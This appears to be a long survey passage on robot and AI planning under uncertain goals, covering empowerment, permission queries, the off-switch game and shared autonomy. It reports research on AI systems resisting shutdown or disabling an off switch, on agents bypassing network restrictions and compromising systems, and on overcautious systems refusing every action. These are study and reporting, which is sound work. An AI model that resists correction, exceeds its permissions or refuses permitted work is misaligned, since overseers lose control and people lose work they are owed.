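The figures leave out the work of preparation, so they suit a robot that would otherwise be idle. By the tenth task, a robot that anticipated without preparing came close to the prepared robot's cost, because it had tidied the world a little with each task. *Anticipatory Planning for Performant Long-Lived Robot in Large-Scale Home-Like Environments* (2024) extended the method to large home-like environments. *Anticipatory Task and Motion Planning* (2024) extended it to tasks where the robot must also work out exact positions and movements. In the second paper, the robot prepares by searching through small rearrangements of the objects and keeping those that lower the expected cost.

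### An assistant that keeps its options may be gathering power

The formula for the waiting game rewards the assistant for being able to achieve many goals, which is a form of power. If Alice switches the robot off, it can't bake any pie, so $\bar V$ is zero and staying on looks right under every candidate. Turner's dissertation proves that in a wide range of environments, most reward functions have an optimal policy that keeps the agent's options open and avoids deactivation. Turner and colleagues warn that a real assistant might prevent people from correcting it. Their model doesn't capture this danger because it assumes that the person's message always reaches the assistant.

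AUP has a partial safeguard, since it penalises any change in the assistant's abilities, including gains. Turner and colleagues also tried penalising only gains, which produced the same behaviour in both grids. Another approach is to count the person's options instead of the assistant's, as empowerment does. If Alice can switch the robot off, she has one more way to affect what happens. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, argue that a system rewarded for human power would accept correction for similar reasons. But they also expect it to protect itself from harm, because it can't empower anyone if it is broken. Such an assistant might therefore still resist a shutdown that it wrongly judged to be bad for people.

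Developers could also measure an agent's empowerment and watch for sudden rises. *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (2025) presents an estimator for agents that work in text, and finds that empowerment correlates strongly with success at web and tool-use tasks. This makes empowerment less useful as a warning sign, since a rise may only mean that the agent is doing its job well.

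### Open options cost time

The OECD notes that there is nothing to gain from delaying a choice if the uncertainty will never be resolved. Delay can also do irreversible harm. Governments that postpone action on global warming avoid spending money they can't recover, but the warming in the meantime may be impossible to reverse.

The formulas already account for what is given up to keep choices open. The driver loses a point for each minute spent waiting in the centre, and the robot should order both menus only if getting a refund costs little enough. It is less certain how often option value changes real decisions. In a study of forests in Costa Rica that the OECD describes, option value mattered much less than ordinary questions about what the forest was worth. But in a survey of 158 people about cleaning up a lake in Iowa, respondents wanted compensation for giving up the chance to learn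 more, and the amount was over 75 per cent of what they would pay for the cleanup.

The objection is harder to answer for empowerment, because people often want to give up options. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* gives the example of a couple who decide to have a child and so have fewer places to go on holiday. An assistant that maximised their options would discourage them from having the child. In the waiting game this problem ends at step $\tau$, when the assistant switches to the reward that the person has revealed. An assistant that pursues empowerment alone never makes this switch, so a designer should use empowerment only until the person decides, and then make the assistant follow the decision.

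### More options for one person can mean fewer for another

Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, simulated an assistant that helps one user in a small grid where a bystander is also trying to reach places. The assistant can move boxes that block the way. They trained it either to maximise the user's empowerment or to infer and serve the user's goal. For each type of assistant, they counted the layouts, out of 100, in which the bystander had less empowerment than with an assistant that acted at random.

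| What the assistant can do | Maximises empowerment | Infers the goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

The assistant did not harm the bystander deliberately. In one layout the bystander began trapped in a corner, and the assistant never moved the box because the user had no reason to go there. The comparison is also a partial defence of empowerment, because goal inference did more harm in the two conditions where the difference was statistically significant. Yang and colleagues suggest that the goal-inferring assistant froze the bystander so often because it treated the bystander's movements as interference.

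They then tried rewarding the assistant for the sum of both people's empowerment. In the 106 layouts where the original assistant had disempowered the bystander, this raised the bystander's empowerment in 52 per cent and made no significant difference in the rest. The user earned significantly less reward. Computing the sum also requires the assistant to know what each bystander can do, which becomes unrealistic when there are many of them.

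Expected costs are easier to add up when all the agents share the same objective. *Courteous Anticipation* (Talukder, Phillips and Stein, 2026) extends anticipatory planning to several robots in one building. Each robot adds up the expected cost of the next task for all of them, with a separate network for each robot's duties. In a simulated restaurant, only the cleaner can wash dishes, so a dirty bowl that the cleaner leaves on the counter holds up the cook and the server. Courteous planning reduced the total cost by 20.5 per cent compared with planning each task alone, and by 6.7 per cent compared with robots that anticipated only their own tasks. In a home with two robots of similar abilities, the reductions were 10.4 and 4.5 per cent.

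People who share a kitchen may not accept a sum, because it allows one person's gain to pay for another's loss. Heitzig and Potham propose a different total. They first measure each person's power by the goals that person could achieve, where someone who can be sure of achieving any one of $k$ goals has $\log_2 k$ bits. They then combine the individual figures $I_h$ as

$$P = -\log_2 \sum_h 2^{-\xi I_h},$$

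where a larger $\xi$ gives more weight to the person with the least power. Take $\xi = 1$ and two housemates. If one can make four dishes and the other only one, their power is 2 bits and 0 bits, and $P$ is about $-0.32$. If each can make two dishes, both have 1 bit and $P$ is 0. A plain sum is 2 bits in both cases. Under this formula, no number of extra dishes for the first housemate would raise $P$ above 0 while the second can still make only one. Heitzig and Potham derive the formula from a list of conditions that a fair measure should meet, and they leave tests of it to a companion paper.

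## What to do when no step is good under every candidate

The robot can keep its choices open only while it has a step that does so. Sometimes every available step, including waiting, is wrong under some candidate reward. The robot then has to choose which loss to risk, or find someone who can settle which reward is correct.

### How a list can leave no robust step

Suppose Alice leaves a note asking the robot to see to the hedge by this evening. She wants it either as tall as possible, for privacy, or as short as possible, for light, and the note doesn't say which. Each centimetre of height adds a point under the first candidate reward and subtracts a point under the second. Let $M$ and $m$ be the highest and lowest totals that any policy can earn under the first reward. A policy that earns $J$ under the first reward earns $-J$ under the second, so it is best under both only if $J = M$ and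 $J = m$. This requires $M = m$, in which case all policies are equally good.

A first step can still be reward-robust if the robot can reach both $M$ and $m$ after taking it. Suppose the hedge is 200 cm tall, the robot has six hours, and it can cut 10 cm an hour once it has spent an hour fetching the shears. Fetching them now keeps the full range from 150 to 200 cm within reach, so this step passes the strict test. Once the robot has the shears, no step passes, because cutting for an hour puts 200 cm out of reach and waiting for an hour puts 150 cm out of reach.

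When time is short, waiting can lose reward under some candidates while acting loses reward under others, so doing nothing is also a reward-dependent choice. But the losses can be very unequal. If the only shop with cherries closes before the robot can reach Alice, buying them loses 2 points if she wants a different kind of pie, and not buying them loses 10 if she wants cherry. Neither choice passes the strict test, but buying passes if the test tolerates a loss of 2 points.

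The problem is worse when the list contains every possible reward function. For any outcome, some function on the list gives 1 point for that outcome and nothing for any other, so a step that rules out any outcome fails under some candidate. Making the crust rules out having a full bag of flour, and waiting rules out having a crust by three o'clock, so both fail. If rewards can also depend on the action itself, and later rewards count for less, no step passes in any state where the robot has a choice, because for each step some candidate rewards only an alternative.

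### Asking for permission

A robot that treats every change as forbidden until someone permits it can also be left with no good step. This happens in the switch problem described earlier, because standing still never turns off the switch. *Querying to Find a Safe Policy Under Uncertain Safety Constraints* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2020) studies such a robot, which has a probability that each unknown feature is free to change. The robot asks about one feature at a time, aiming to ask as few questions as possible on average. It stops when it has a plan that reaches the goal and changes only permitted features, or when it has proved that no such plan exists.

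The robot only needs to consider asking about unknown features that some *dominating policy* would change, because no others can affect the outcome. A dominating policy is the best safe plan for at least one way of dividing the unknown features into free ones, which the robot may change, and locked ones, which it must never change. Zhang and colleagues give an example with four unknown features, pictured here as carpets. Both useful routes to a switch cross carpet 1, then one crosses carpet 2 and the other crosses carpet 3. Neither crosses carpet 4, so the robot never needs to ask about it.

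Two conditions determine when the robot can stop:

- No safe plan exists if every dominating policy changes at least one locked feature. The two routes here change {1, 2} and {1, 3}, so it is enough that carpet 1 is locked, or that carpets 2 and 3 both are.
- A safe plan exists if every *irreducible infeasible set* contains at least one free feature. Such a set is a group of features that blocks every route when all of them are locked, but stops doing so as soon as one of them is free. Here the sets are {1} and {2, 3}.

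Each condition is a *set-cover* problem, which means picking items until every group on a list contains at least one picked item. The robot's version is harder than usual because the robot can choose which carpet to ask about but not the answer.

Suppose carpet 1 is free with probability 0.5, and carpets 2 and 3 with probability 0.6 each. An obvious heuristic is to take the route most likely to be safe and ask about its likeliest carpet, which here is carpet 2. If carpet 2 is free, the robot asks about carpet 1 and is finished after two questions. If it is locked, the robot asks about carpet 3, and then about carpet 1 if carpet 3 is free. The average is

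$$0.6 \times 2 + 0.4\,(0.4 \times 2 + 0.6 \times 3) = 2.24$$

questions. The best order starts with carpet 1, because a "no" ends the matter at once. After a "yes", the robot asks about carpet 2, and about carpet 3 only if carpet 2 is locked, for an average of $1 + 0.5\,(1 + 0.4) = 1.7$.

Zhang and colleagues' set-cover heuristic finds this order by scoring each feature on its expected progress towards both conditions. The score is the probability that the feature is free times the share of the remaining infeasible sets that contain it, plus the probability that it is locked times the share of the remaining routes that use it. Carpet 1 scores $0.5 \times \tfrac12 + 0.5 \times 1 = 0.75$, and carpets 2 and 3 score 0.5 each.

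This score can make the robot ask questions in a poor order when one outcome is much likelier than the other. If carpet 1 is free with probability 0.9 and carpets 2 and 3 are each free with probability 0.1, the set-cover heuristic still starts with carpet 1 and needs 2.71 questions on average. Because a safe route is unlikely, the robot needs only 2.09 if it first tries to prove that none exists by asking about carpets 2 and 3. A second heuristic finds this order. For each outcome, it divides the number of sets still to cover by the largest number that one question can be expected to cover, then weights the result by the probability of that outcome.

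Both heuristics needed close to the fewest possible questions in simulated grids of 36 squares with 10 to 14 carpets, and they did better than the simpler rules that Zhang and colleagues tried. The second was slightly better and took slightly longer to compute. The time needed to find the exact best order grows in proportion to $3^n$ for $n$ relevant features, since each can be free, locked or unknown. With 14 carpets it took about 41 seconds per question. Rules that aimed at only one of the two outcomes did well when that outcome was likely and badly otherwise. Results were similar in a grid of 100 squares with 40 carpets, where the robot had five seconds to find as many of the sets as it could.

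The method assumes that permission for one feature reveals nothing about another. The safe plan it finds may be a poor one, and each request for permission takes up someone's attention. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes that people cannot approve every action once agents carry out long chains of them. It recommends approvals at set points, chosen by how risky, sensitive and reversible an action is, with fewer for agents that have proved reliable. The robot in Alice's garden would then ask before cutting the hedge but not before fetching the shears.

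### Improving a poor plan with one question

Sometimes the robot has a safe but bad plan and may interrupt the person only once. The 2018 method of Zhang and colleagues chooses a single question about $k$ features, and the person answers yes or no for each. In the switch problem, the algorithm first finds the dominating policies without checking every combination of permissions. It plans with no features locked, then locks features that the routes found so far would disturb and plans again, which yields the four routes already described. The robot doesn't ask about the third box or the third door because none of these routes disturbs them. A pruning rule also lets the algorithm skip 11 of the 16 combinations of the other four features.

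Suppose the routes have the following values, and the robot also knows a long way round that disturbs nothing.

| Route | What it disturbs | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Across the carpet | Carpet | 10 |
| Past box 1 | Box 1, door 2 | 8 |
| Past box 2 | Box 2, door 2 | 7 |
| Round the boxes | Door 2 | 4 |
| Long way round | Nothing | 0 |

The regret of a question is how much more the robot could have earned by asking a different question of the same size. Its largest value is

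$$\mathrm{MR}(q) = \max_{\pi}\left(V^{\pi} - V_{q \,\cap\, F(\pi)}\right),$$

where $\pi$ ranges over the dominating policies that change at most $k$ unknown features and $F(\pi)$ is the set of unknown features that $\pi$ changes. $V_X$ is the value of the best plan that changes no unknown features outside $X$. With $k = 2$, the possible questions compare as follows.

| Question about | Worst case | Largest regret |
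|---|---|---|
| Carpet and door 2 | Only box 1 and door 2 are free | 4 |
| Carpet and either box | Only box 1 and door 2 are free | 8 |
| Door 2 and either box | Only the carpet is free | 10 |
| Both boxes | Only the carpet is free | 10 |

Under minimax regret, the robot asks about the carpet and door 2. If Alice permits only the door, the robot goes round the boxes, earns 4, and loses at most 4 by not asking about box 1. Asking about a box without asking about the door can't help, because both routes that move a box also open the door.

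A greedy method that adds features to the question one route at a time would choose the same question here, but it can choose a worse one in other cases. In a three-carpet example from Zhang and colleagues' slides, the best route crosses carpets 1 and 2. The greedy method asks about those two, which fills the question, and its worst-case regret is 10. Asking about carpets 1 and 3 instead reduces the worst-case regret to 1.

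The exact algorithm, MMRQ-k, starts with any question and finds the route that gives that question the most regret. It adds the route's features to a pool, tries other questions drawn from the pool, and stops when the pool no longer grows. In 1,500 random grids with ten carpets, it always found the minimax-regret question, much faster than checking every question. The greedy method was faster still. Its questions were about as good when $k$ was small, and the gap in quality was largest when the robot could ask about four of ten relevant carpets. If $k$ is close to the number of relevant features, even a random question does well.

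Zhang and colleagues also let the robot ask whether it may open a door as long as it closes it afterwards. The greedy method then used both parts of its question on door 2, asking whether it could leave the door open and whether it could open and reclose it. MMRQ-k asked about door 2 and the carpet, since closing a door takes only one extra step. In larger problems, a designer may have to use shortcuts, such as assuming that all boxes have the same status and asking about one. If the boxes do share a status, shortcuts in choosing the question can make the question less useful but can't make the robot unsafe, because it still changes only what the person has permitted.

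### Preparing for several candidates, or settling for a compromise

If nobody can answer yet, the robot can move to a position fairly close to every possible goal. *Finding Centroids and Minimum Covering States in Planning* (Pozanco, E-Martín et al., 2019) defines two such positions. A *centroid* is a state that minimizes the average distance to the possible goals, and a *minimum covering state* is one that minimizes the maximum distance.

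Suppose Alice will call the robot to the kitchen, the hall or the garden gate, which are 0, 2 and 10 minutes along a path.

| Where the robot waits | Average time to the goal | Longest time to the goal |
|---|---|---|
| Hall (2 minutes along) | 3⅓ | 8 |
| Halfway to the gate (5 minutes along) | 4⅓ | 5 |

The hall is the centroid, and the halfway point is the minimum covering state. A robot that knew the goal in advance would already be waiting there, so the distances are also regrets. The halfway point therefore minimises the largest regret, and the hall minimises the average regret. *Anticipatory Counterplanning* (2022) defines the centroid with a weight for each goal:

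$$\frac{1}{|\mathcal{G}|}\sum_{G \in \mathcal{G}} w_G\, h^*(s, G),$$

where $\mathcal{G}$ is the set of goals, $w_G$ is the weight of goal $G$, and $h^*(s,G)$ is the distance from state $s$ to it. If the weights are proportional to probabilities and the gate has a probability of 0.6, with 0.2 for each of the others, the centroid moves to the gate.

Most planning problems have too many states to check one by one. To avoid this, *A Compilation Based Approach to Finding Centroids and Minimum Covering States* turns the search into an ordinary planning problem with one imaginary agent per goal. The agents act together up to some point and then separate. The planner counts only the actions after they separate, so the method suits a robot that would otherwise be idle. It also needs a way back from each position, so it would stop a robot from using up something Alice wants only if a goal depends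 on it. The method was orders of magnitude faster than the 2019 one, and Pozanco, Torralba and Borrajo (2024), in *Computing Planning Centroids and Minimum Covering States Using Symbolic Bidirectional Search*, reported algorithms that scale much better still.

When the deadline arrives without an answer, the robot may have to choose an outcome that isn't best under any candidate, as when it leaves Alice's parcel at the shop. For the hedge, it can compare the worst-case regret of each option, which is 50 points if it leaves the hedge alone or cuts as much as it can, and 25 if it cuts the hedge to 175 cm. Averaging the two rewards doesn't help it choose, because if they are equally likely, every height is worth zero on average. For any pair of opposite rewards, the smallest possible worst-case regret is $(M-m)/2$. An answer that arrives before any cutting starts is worth the same amount on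 average, so the robot should be willing to sacrifice up to 25 points to get one.

A compromise requires a useful option between the extremes. Half a hedge gives Alice some privacy and some light, but a pie with half of each filling may please her less than a pie with either one alone. Tossing a coin between the extremes gives the same average regret as the compromise under each reward, but, as with the randomly chosen pie, Alice may bear the full loss.

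### Stopping

Permission questions can also show that the robot should give up. In the switch problem, if Alice says that the robot may not dirty the carpet or open door 2, no useful route remains and the questions about the boxes no longer matter. Zhang and colleagues' 2020 algorithm then ends the task and reports that no safe policy exists. After that report, Alice can turn off the switch herself or decide that a dirty carpet is acceptable after all.

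*Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* (2025) tested a simpler version with language-model agents on a benchmark of risky and ambiguous tasks. Giving the agents an explicit option to quit made them substantially safer and only slightly less helpful. An agent that quit might have been able to finish the task if it had asked a clarifying question instead.

An agent can also stop too often. *Can an AI Agent Safely Run a Government?* (2024) describes a way to make any policy safe by allowing only actions that a model of the world can verify as safe. The less accurate the model, the fewer actions it can verify, and eventually the system refuses to do anything. The same happens to a robot with too many locked features.

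Stopping can also do harm. A robot that stops work on the hedge with an hour left has in effect decided to leave it tall, and one that stops cooking with the oven on may burn something. The robot should therefore report the problem early, while the person can still act, and leave things in a state that does no damage.

An agent that can't finish its task within its permissions may also be able to bypass them. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) reports that agents in OpenAI's internal evaluations bypassed network restrictions between May and July 2026, and compromised parts of OpenAI's and Hugging Face's systems. Microsoft AI's draft code of conduct, published that September, forbids its models to expand their scope without authorisation or to resist correction or shutdown. The off-switch game concerns whether a machine would have its own reason to accept such correction.

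### When it pays to leave the decision to a person

Suppose the robot is about to pull up a plant that it thinks has an 80 per cent chance of being a weed. Removing a weed is worth 10 points, and removing something Alice planted loses 20. Pulling the plant is worth $0.8 \times 10 - 0.2 \times 20 = 4$ points on average, and leaving it is worth 0. If the robot asks Alice first, she lets it pull the plant only if the plant is a weed, so asking is worth $0.8 \times 10 = 8$ points on average.

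Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, put this choice in a general form. A robot can act at once, which earns an unknown amount $U$ and bypasses the person. It can switch itself off, which earns 0. Or it can propose the action and wait, and the person then either lets it go ahead or switches it off. If the person always chooses correctly, the robot's gain from waiting over its next best option is

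$$\Delta = \min\left\{\mathbb{E}[U \mid U>0]\Pr(U>0),\; \mathbb{E}[-U \mid U<0]\Pr(U<0)\right\}.$$

For the weed, the gain is 4, the smaller of 8 and 4. The gain is never negative, and it is positive whenever the robot thinks the action might be good and might be bad. The robot has no reason to disable its off switch, because a person who presses it gives the robot information about $U$. If the robot treated a press as a random event, like a lightning strike, it would see no benefit in leaving the switch working.

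The gain from waiting depends on Alice's judgement. If she decides correctly with probability $r$, waiting is worth $8r - 4(1-r) = 12r - 4$, which beats pulling the plant only when $r$ is above two thirds. If the robot is 95 per cent sure that the plant is a weed, waiting is better only if Alice is right more than about 90 per cent of the time. If the robot is certain, waiting gains nothing when Alice is always right and does worse than pulling the plant when she is not. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a car driving an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, which should not offer the child an off switch.

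They also derived an exact condition for a robot whose belief about $U$ is a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$. Write $\pi(U)$ for the probability that the person allows the action. Then

$$\Delta = \sigma^2\,\mathbb{E}[\pi'(U)] - |\mu|\Pr(C),$$

where $\pi'$ measures how quickly approval rises with the true value, and $C$ is the event that the person overrules the robot's best guess. With $\mu = 1$ and $\sigma = 2$, a perfect judge gives a gain of about $0.70 - 0.31 = 0.39$. Someone who approves or refuses at random gives a loss of 0.5, because her refusals carry no information. *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games* (2025) reduces the game to two probabilities, one for the robot's belief that the action is preferable and one for the person's rationality. If the two kinds of mistake are equally bad and an irrational person always chooses wrongly, the robot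 should wait whenever the person's probability of being rational is higher than the probability that its own best guess is right.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that making a machine very unsure of a person's wishes makes it easy to control but much less useful. The machine was most valuable when its uncertainty matched the real uncertainty, and extra uncertainty reduced its value more when it had more actions to choose from. They also point out that their machine has only one source of information about the person's wishes. A machine with other sources might disable its off switch, learn what it needs from them, and then decide what to do.

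### When neither side knows everything

In the original game, the person knows everything the robot knows. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, removed that assumption and found that a robot may do better by not waiting for the person, even if the person is perfectly rational. In their example, an assistant has code that will delete files. The user knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and the assistant knows whether the code is legacy or modern. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code earns 0.

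| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always waits, the user refuses on version 1.0, where running the code averages −1, and agrees on version 2.0, where it averages +2. The pair's overall average is then 1. It rises to $(3 - 1 + 0 + 5)/4 = 7/4$ if the assistant runs legacy code without asking and waits only with modern code.

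In the example, if the assistant could tell the user which kind of code it had, she would make the right choice in every case, and the average would be 2. Garber and colleagues proved that the assistant can always defer if it can communicate everything it has observed. But in some games, letting the assistant send a limited message, or giving the user more information, makes the assistant defer less often.

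A person can learn something from the fact that a robot asks a question, if she interprets it correctly. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (Tong, 2026) describes a warehouse robot whose sensors show that a shelf bracket is about to give way. Taking an item from the shelf is worth −840 points on average if the bracket is faulty and 430 if it is sound. The operator can't see the bracket and thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that it is faulty, so she expects a gain of 49 and would approve. Asking loses 100 points, so the robot takes the item without asking, and the stack falls. If both understand that the robot asks only when it has found a fault, she takes the question as a warning and stops it. The robot is only 50 per cent sure that the operator's priorities make the accident so bad, but asking still gains $0.3\,(0.5 \times 840 - 100) = 96$ points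 on average over never asking. A designer can get the same benefit more simply by having the robot say why it is asking.

### When the person has no definite preference

Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, rebuilt the off-switch game so that the robot learns the person's preferences from examples, such as choices between risottos with different amounts of butter. As in earlier work, they found that deferring to a rational person is never worse than the alternatives, but that a robot with no uncertainty about what she wants never defers if she makes mistakes. They then simulated 1,000 cases, giving the robot 30 noisy preferences each time. A robot that kept only its single best estimate never deferred. Three robots that tracked their uncertainty, with varying exactness, sometimes deferred and made similar decisions to one another. Adding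 a penalty for sending messages removed the incentive to defer from any robot that was certain, even with a rational person.

Their longer paper, *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, from later in 2025, considers a person with two aims and no fixed way to trade them off. Suppose Alice cares about both taste and health, and a robot makes her choose between a tastier pie and a healthier one. She may pick the tastier one today and the healthier one tomorrow. Benavoli and colleagues proved that a robot that assumes she has a single reward function will treat these reversals as mistakes. If the robot is also certain of what she wants, it will then stop deferring to her, even though she has been rational. Developers often train language models on such forced choices, in which raters must say which of two answers is better.

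The proposed remedy is to let Alice say that neither pie is better. The robot then keeps two reward functions and treats one option as better than another only if it scores higher on both. Under this rule, no other option beats deferring to a rational person. This is weaker than the original result, in which deferring was the best choice, because options that win on different reward functions can't be ranked against each other. Allowing incomplete preferences can therefore create more cases in which no step is clearly right, and the robot needs Alice or a rule of its own to settle them.

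Even when deferring is the robot's best choice, that choice depends on the robot's beliefs, which may be wrong. For shutdown instructions, Benavoli and colleagues propose a stricter guarantee, a *lexicographic* ranking that puts obeying the instruction before the task, however much the task is worth. A large fixed penalty for disobedience would not be enough, because a long enough series of tasks could outweigh it. Strict priority suits shutdown because the instruction is clear and designers can plan for its effects, for example by having a qualified pilot ready when an autopilot switches off. It works less well for vaguer rules. A robot that put "do not kill" above everything might refuse to fetch coffee by car, since driving always carries some risk of killing someone.

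## Assisting a person who is moving toward one of several goals

Alice answers a question all at once, but a person who is already at work reveals the goal gradually, because each movement fits some goals better than others. Meanwhile, the robot can help if it finds an action that suits every goal the person may still have.

In *shared autonomy*, a person and a robot control the same device or work on the same task, and the person is usually moving toward one of several possible goals. For example, a person with a motor impairment may use a joystick to steer a robot arm toward one of several objects on a table. The joystick controls only two kinds of movement at a time, so the person has to keep pressing a button to change which two. The robot can add its own movements, but nobody has told it which object the person wants.

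### Predicting one goal or helping with several

Many shared-autonomy systems work in two stages. The robot first predicts the person's goal, and once it is confident enough, it helps the person reach that goal. In the common version, called blending, the arm carries out the mixture

$$\alpha a + (1-\alpha)u,$$

where $u$ is the person's command, $a$ is the robot's command for the predicted goal, and $\alpha$ rises with the robot's confidence.

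Javdani points out two weaknesses. First, the robot never checks the mixture of its steering and the person's. If the person steers left around a vase and the robot steers right, the average of the two may hit the vase. Second, the robot gives little or no help until it is confident about the goal, and on a crowded table that may not happen until the hand has almost arrived.

Javdani's alternative, first published in *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization* (2015), helps with all the goals at once, in proportion to the probability the robot assigns to each.

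### The hindsight-optimisation rule

Let $x$ be the current position of everything on the table, and let $g$ be a possible goal. The robot sees the person's command $u$ before choosing its own action $a$. The functions $Q_g(x,u,a)$ and $V_g(x)$ are the earlier $Q^*$ and $V^*$ for goal $g$, except that they now measure costs, such as time, so lower is better.

With a belief $b$ over the goals, an ideal robot would look for the one policy $\pi$ with the lowest average cost:

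$$V^*(b) = \min_\pi \sum_g b(g)\,V^\pi_g(x).$$

This calculation has to allow for every belief that the person's later commands might produce, which takes too long for an arm that must respond immediately. Javdani therefore swaps the minimum and the sum:

$$V^{\text{HS}}(b) = \sum_g b(g)\,\min_\pi V^\pi_g(x) = \sum_g b(g)\,V_g(x) \;\le\; V^*(b).$$

Each goal now has its own best policy, as if the robot were going to learn the goal before its next step. Researchers call this approximation *hindsight optimisation* or QMDP. The robot then takes the action with the lowest belief-weighted cost:

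$$a^* = \arg\min_a \sum_g b(g)\,Q_g(x,u,a).$$

This is the same as choosing the action with the smallest average loss, where loss is defined as in the earlier test for steps. If a reward-robust step with zero loss exists, the rule picks it or another step that is just as good. If none exists, the rule still picks an action, and the goals the robot believes are most likely count most.

The robot updates its belief about the person's goal from the person's commands and ignores its own movements. Otherwise, it would treat its own movement towards a cup as evidence that the person wanted the cup.

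Javdani also makes two simplifications. The robot computes $Q_g$ as though the person were about to let go of the joystick and leave the robot to finish, and if it can grasp an object in several ways, it uses the lowest cost among them. With these simplifications, the robot can choose a new action 50 times a second.

### The rule on a small table

Suppose a cup stands 40 cm ahead of the robot's hand and 30 cm to the left, and a can stands 40 cm ahead and 30 cm to the right. Each is 50 cm away, and the robot loses 1 point for each centimetre its hand still has to travel. Moving the hand 1 cm forward brings it about 0.8 cm nearer to both objects. Moving it 1 cm towards the cup brings it 1 cm nearer to the cup but only 0.28 cm nearer to the can, an average of 0.64 cm. If the person is equally likely to want either object, the robot therefore moves forward.

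Javdani's robot moves in the direction in which the average cost falls fastest. Here, that direction is the sum of two arrows, one pointing from the hand to each object, with a length equal to that object's probability.

| Probability of the cup | Leftward part | Forward part | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0 | 0.8 | Straight ahead |
| 0.77 | 0.32 | 0.8 | 22° to the left |
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 37° to the left, at the cup |

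If the person pushes forward, the robot's probability for each object stays at one half, because the push is equally likely whichever object the person wants. A push of 1 cm to the left shortens the distance to the cup by 0.6 cm and lengthens the distance to the can by the same amount. Under Javdani's model of the person, that push is $e^{1.2}$, or about 3.3, times as likely if the person wants the cup as if they want the can. The probability that the person wants the cup rises to 0.77, and the robot begins to turn.

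A blending robot might measure its confidence by how close the hand is to the nearest object, and start helping when the hand is within 25 cm. The person would then steer the first half of the way alone.

Moving forward isn't strictly reward-robust, because it loses 0.2 cm per centimetre at the start compared with moving straight to the goal, and more as the hand gets closer. If the person never pushes sideways, the hand stops midway between the objects after 40 cm and still has 30 cm to go. It travels 70 cm in all, compared with 50 cm if the robot had been given the goal.

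### Tests with people

Javdani first compared hindsight optimisation with blending on a simple grasping task. Ten people with experience in robotics used both systems to pick up a canteen, a block and a glass. They were significantly faster with hindsight optimisation and moved the joysticks less, but they tended to prefer blending, with an average of 2.9 on a scale where 1 meant blending, 4 no preference and 7 hindsight optimisation. This preference was not statistically significant, but they felt significantly more in control with blending. One person who had become faster with the new system said, "I still don't like feeling it has a mind of its own." Some of those who preferred blending kept pushing against the robot's movements, while a person who preferred the new system let it do most of the work.

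In the second, harder task, participants used a joystick to line up a fork held by the robot with one of three bites of food on a plate. Javdani recruited 23 able-bodied people and analysed data from 22, who made five attempts with each of four methods: steering alone, blending, hindsight optimisation, and a fully autonomous robot that chose the bite itself. Hindsight optimisation had a significantly higher success rate than steering alone or blending, and was faster than both. Blending was no faster than steering alone. This time people liked hindsight optimisation significantly more than blending, although they again felt less in control with it.

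The likely reason is when the arm had to turn. In the grasping task, the arm needed little turning and could do it near the end, when a blending robot was already confident. In the feeding task, the person first had to turn the fork to point downwards, which took many presses of the mode button. All three bites needed this turn, so, like making the pie crust, it was useful whichever goal the person had. The blending robot took 29.4 seconds on average to become confident enough to help. With hindsight optimisation, the whole task took 18.5 seconds, and eight of the 22 people never pressed the mode button.

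The third study tested teamwork. A person tied ribbons around four boxes while a robot stamped them, and the two could not work on the same box at once. The robot therefore had to predict which box the person would choose and work on a different one. Javdani recruited 28 people and analysed data from 26 of them.

| Robot's method | Trials with a collision | Average total time |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed order | 12 of 26 | 58.6 s |
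| Predict a box, then commit | 8 of 26 | 60.6 s |
| Hindsight optimisation | 0 of 26 | 65.9 s |

Hindsight optimisation also cut the time people spent waiting for the robot to 0.46 seconds, from 1.62 with the fixed order. But it was the slowest method overall, because the robot kept replanning, which slowed its movement. People gave lower ratings after a collision, and the method made no further difference.

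Javdani's last study tried to reduce conflicts between person and robot by learning how each person reacts to help. The 55 participants, recruited online, steered a simulated robot that could help only by switching modes for them. The average penalty per trial was 35.7 points when they steered alone, 18.8 with help from the original rule, and 18.1 with help that allowed for their reactions, so most of the improvement came from having any help. Allowing for reactions also reduced the share of steps on which the person and the robot both switched modes, undoing each other's work, from 5.7 to 3.3 per cent.

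### A rule that never seeks information

Hindsight optimisation assumes, like the parcel robot's planner, that the robot will know the goal after the next step, so it gives no value to an action that would only reveal the goal. Javdani argues that this does little harm in shared autonomy because the person gives commands continuously. When the goals call for different movements, the commands differ too, so the robot gets evidence about the goal when it needs it. A robot that sought information would move the hand to wherever the person's commands would differ most between goals, and earlier work suggests that people find it frustrating to be treated as a source of answers. The argument is weaker if the person's commands are rare or unreliable.

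The person also lacks information, because the robot's belief is invisible. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Legible Shared Autonomy*, studied a robot heading for one of two objects that lie close together. The most efficient path looks the same for both, so the person can't tell whether the robot has understood and keeps steering. Their remedy is to give each movement $a$ a score for how clearly it points to the goal $g^*$ that the robot thinks likeliest:

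$$\log \pi_H(a \mid x, g^*) - \max_{g \ne g^*} \log \pi_H(a \mid x, g),$$

where $\pi_H$ is the probability that a person heading for the given goal would make that movement. The robot balances this score against progress towards $g^*$. On the table with the cup and the can, moving straight ahead scores zero, so the movement that best serves both goals is also one that tells the person nothing about the robot's guess.

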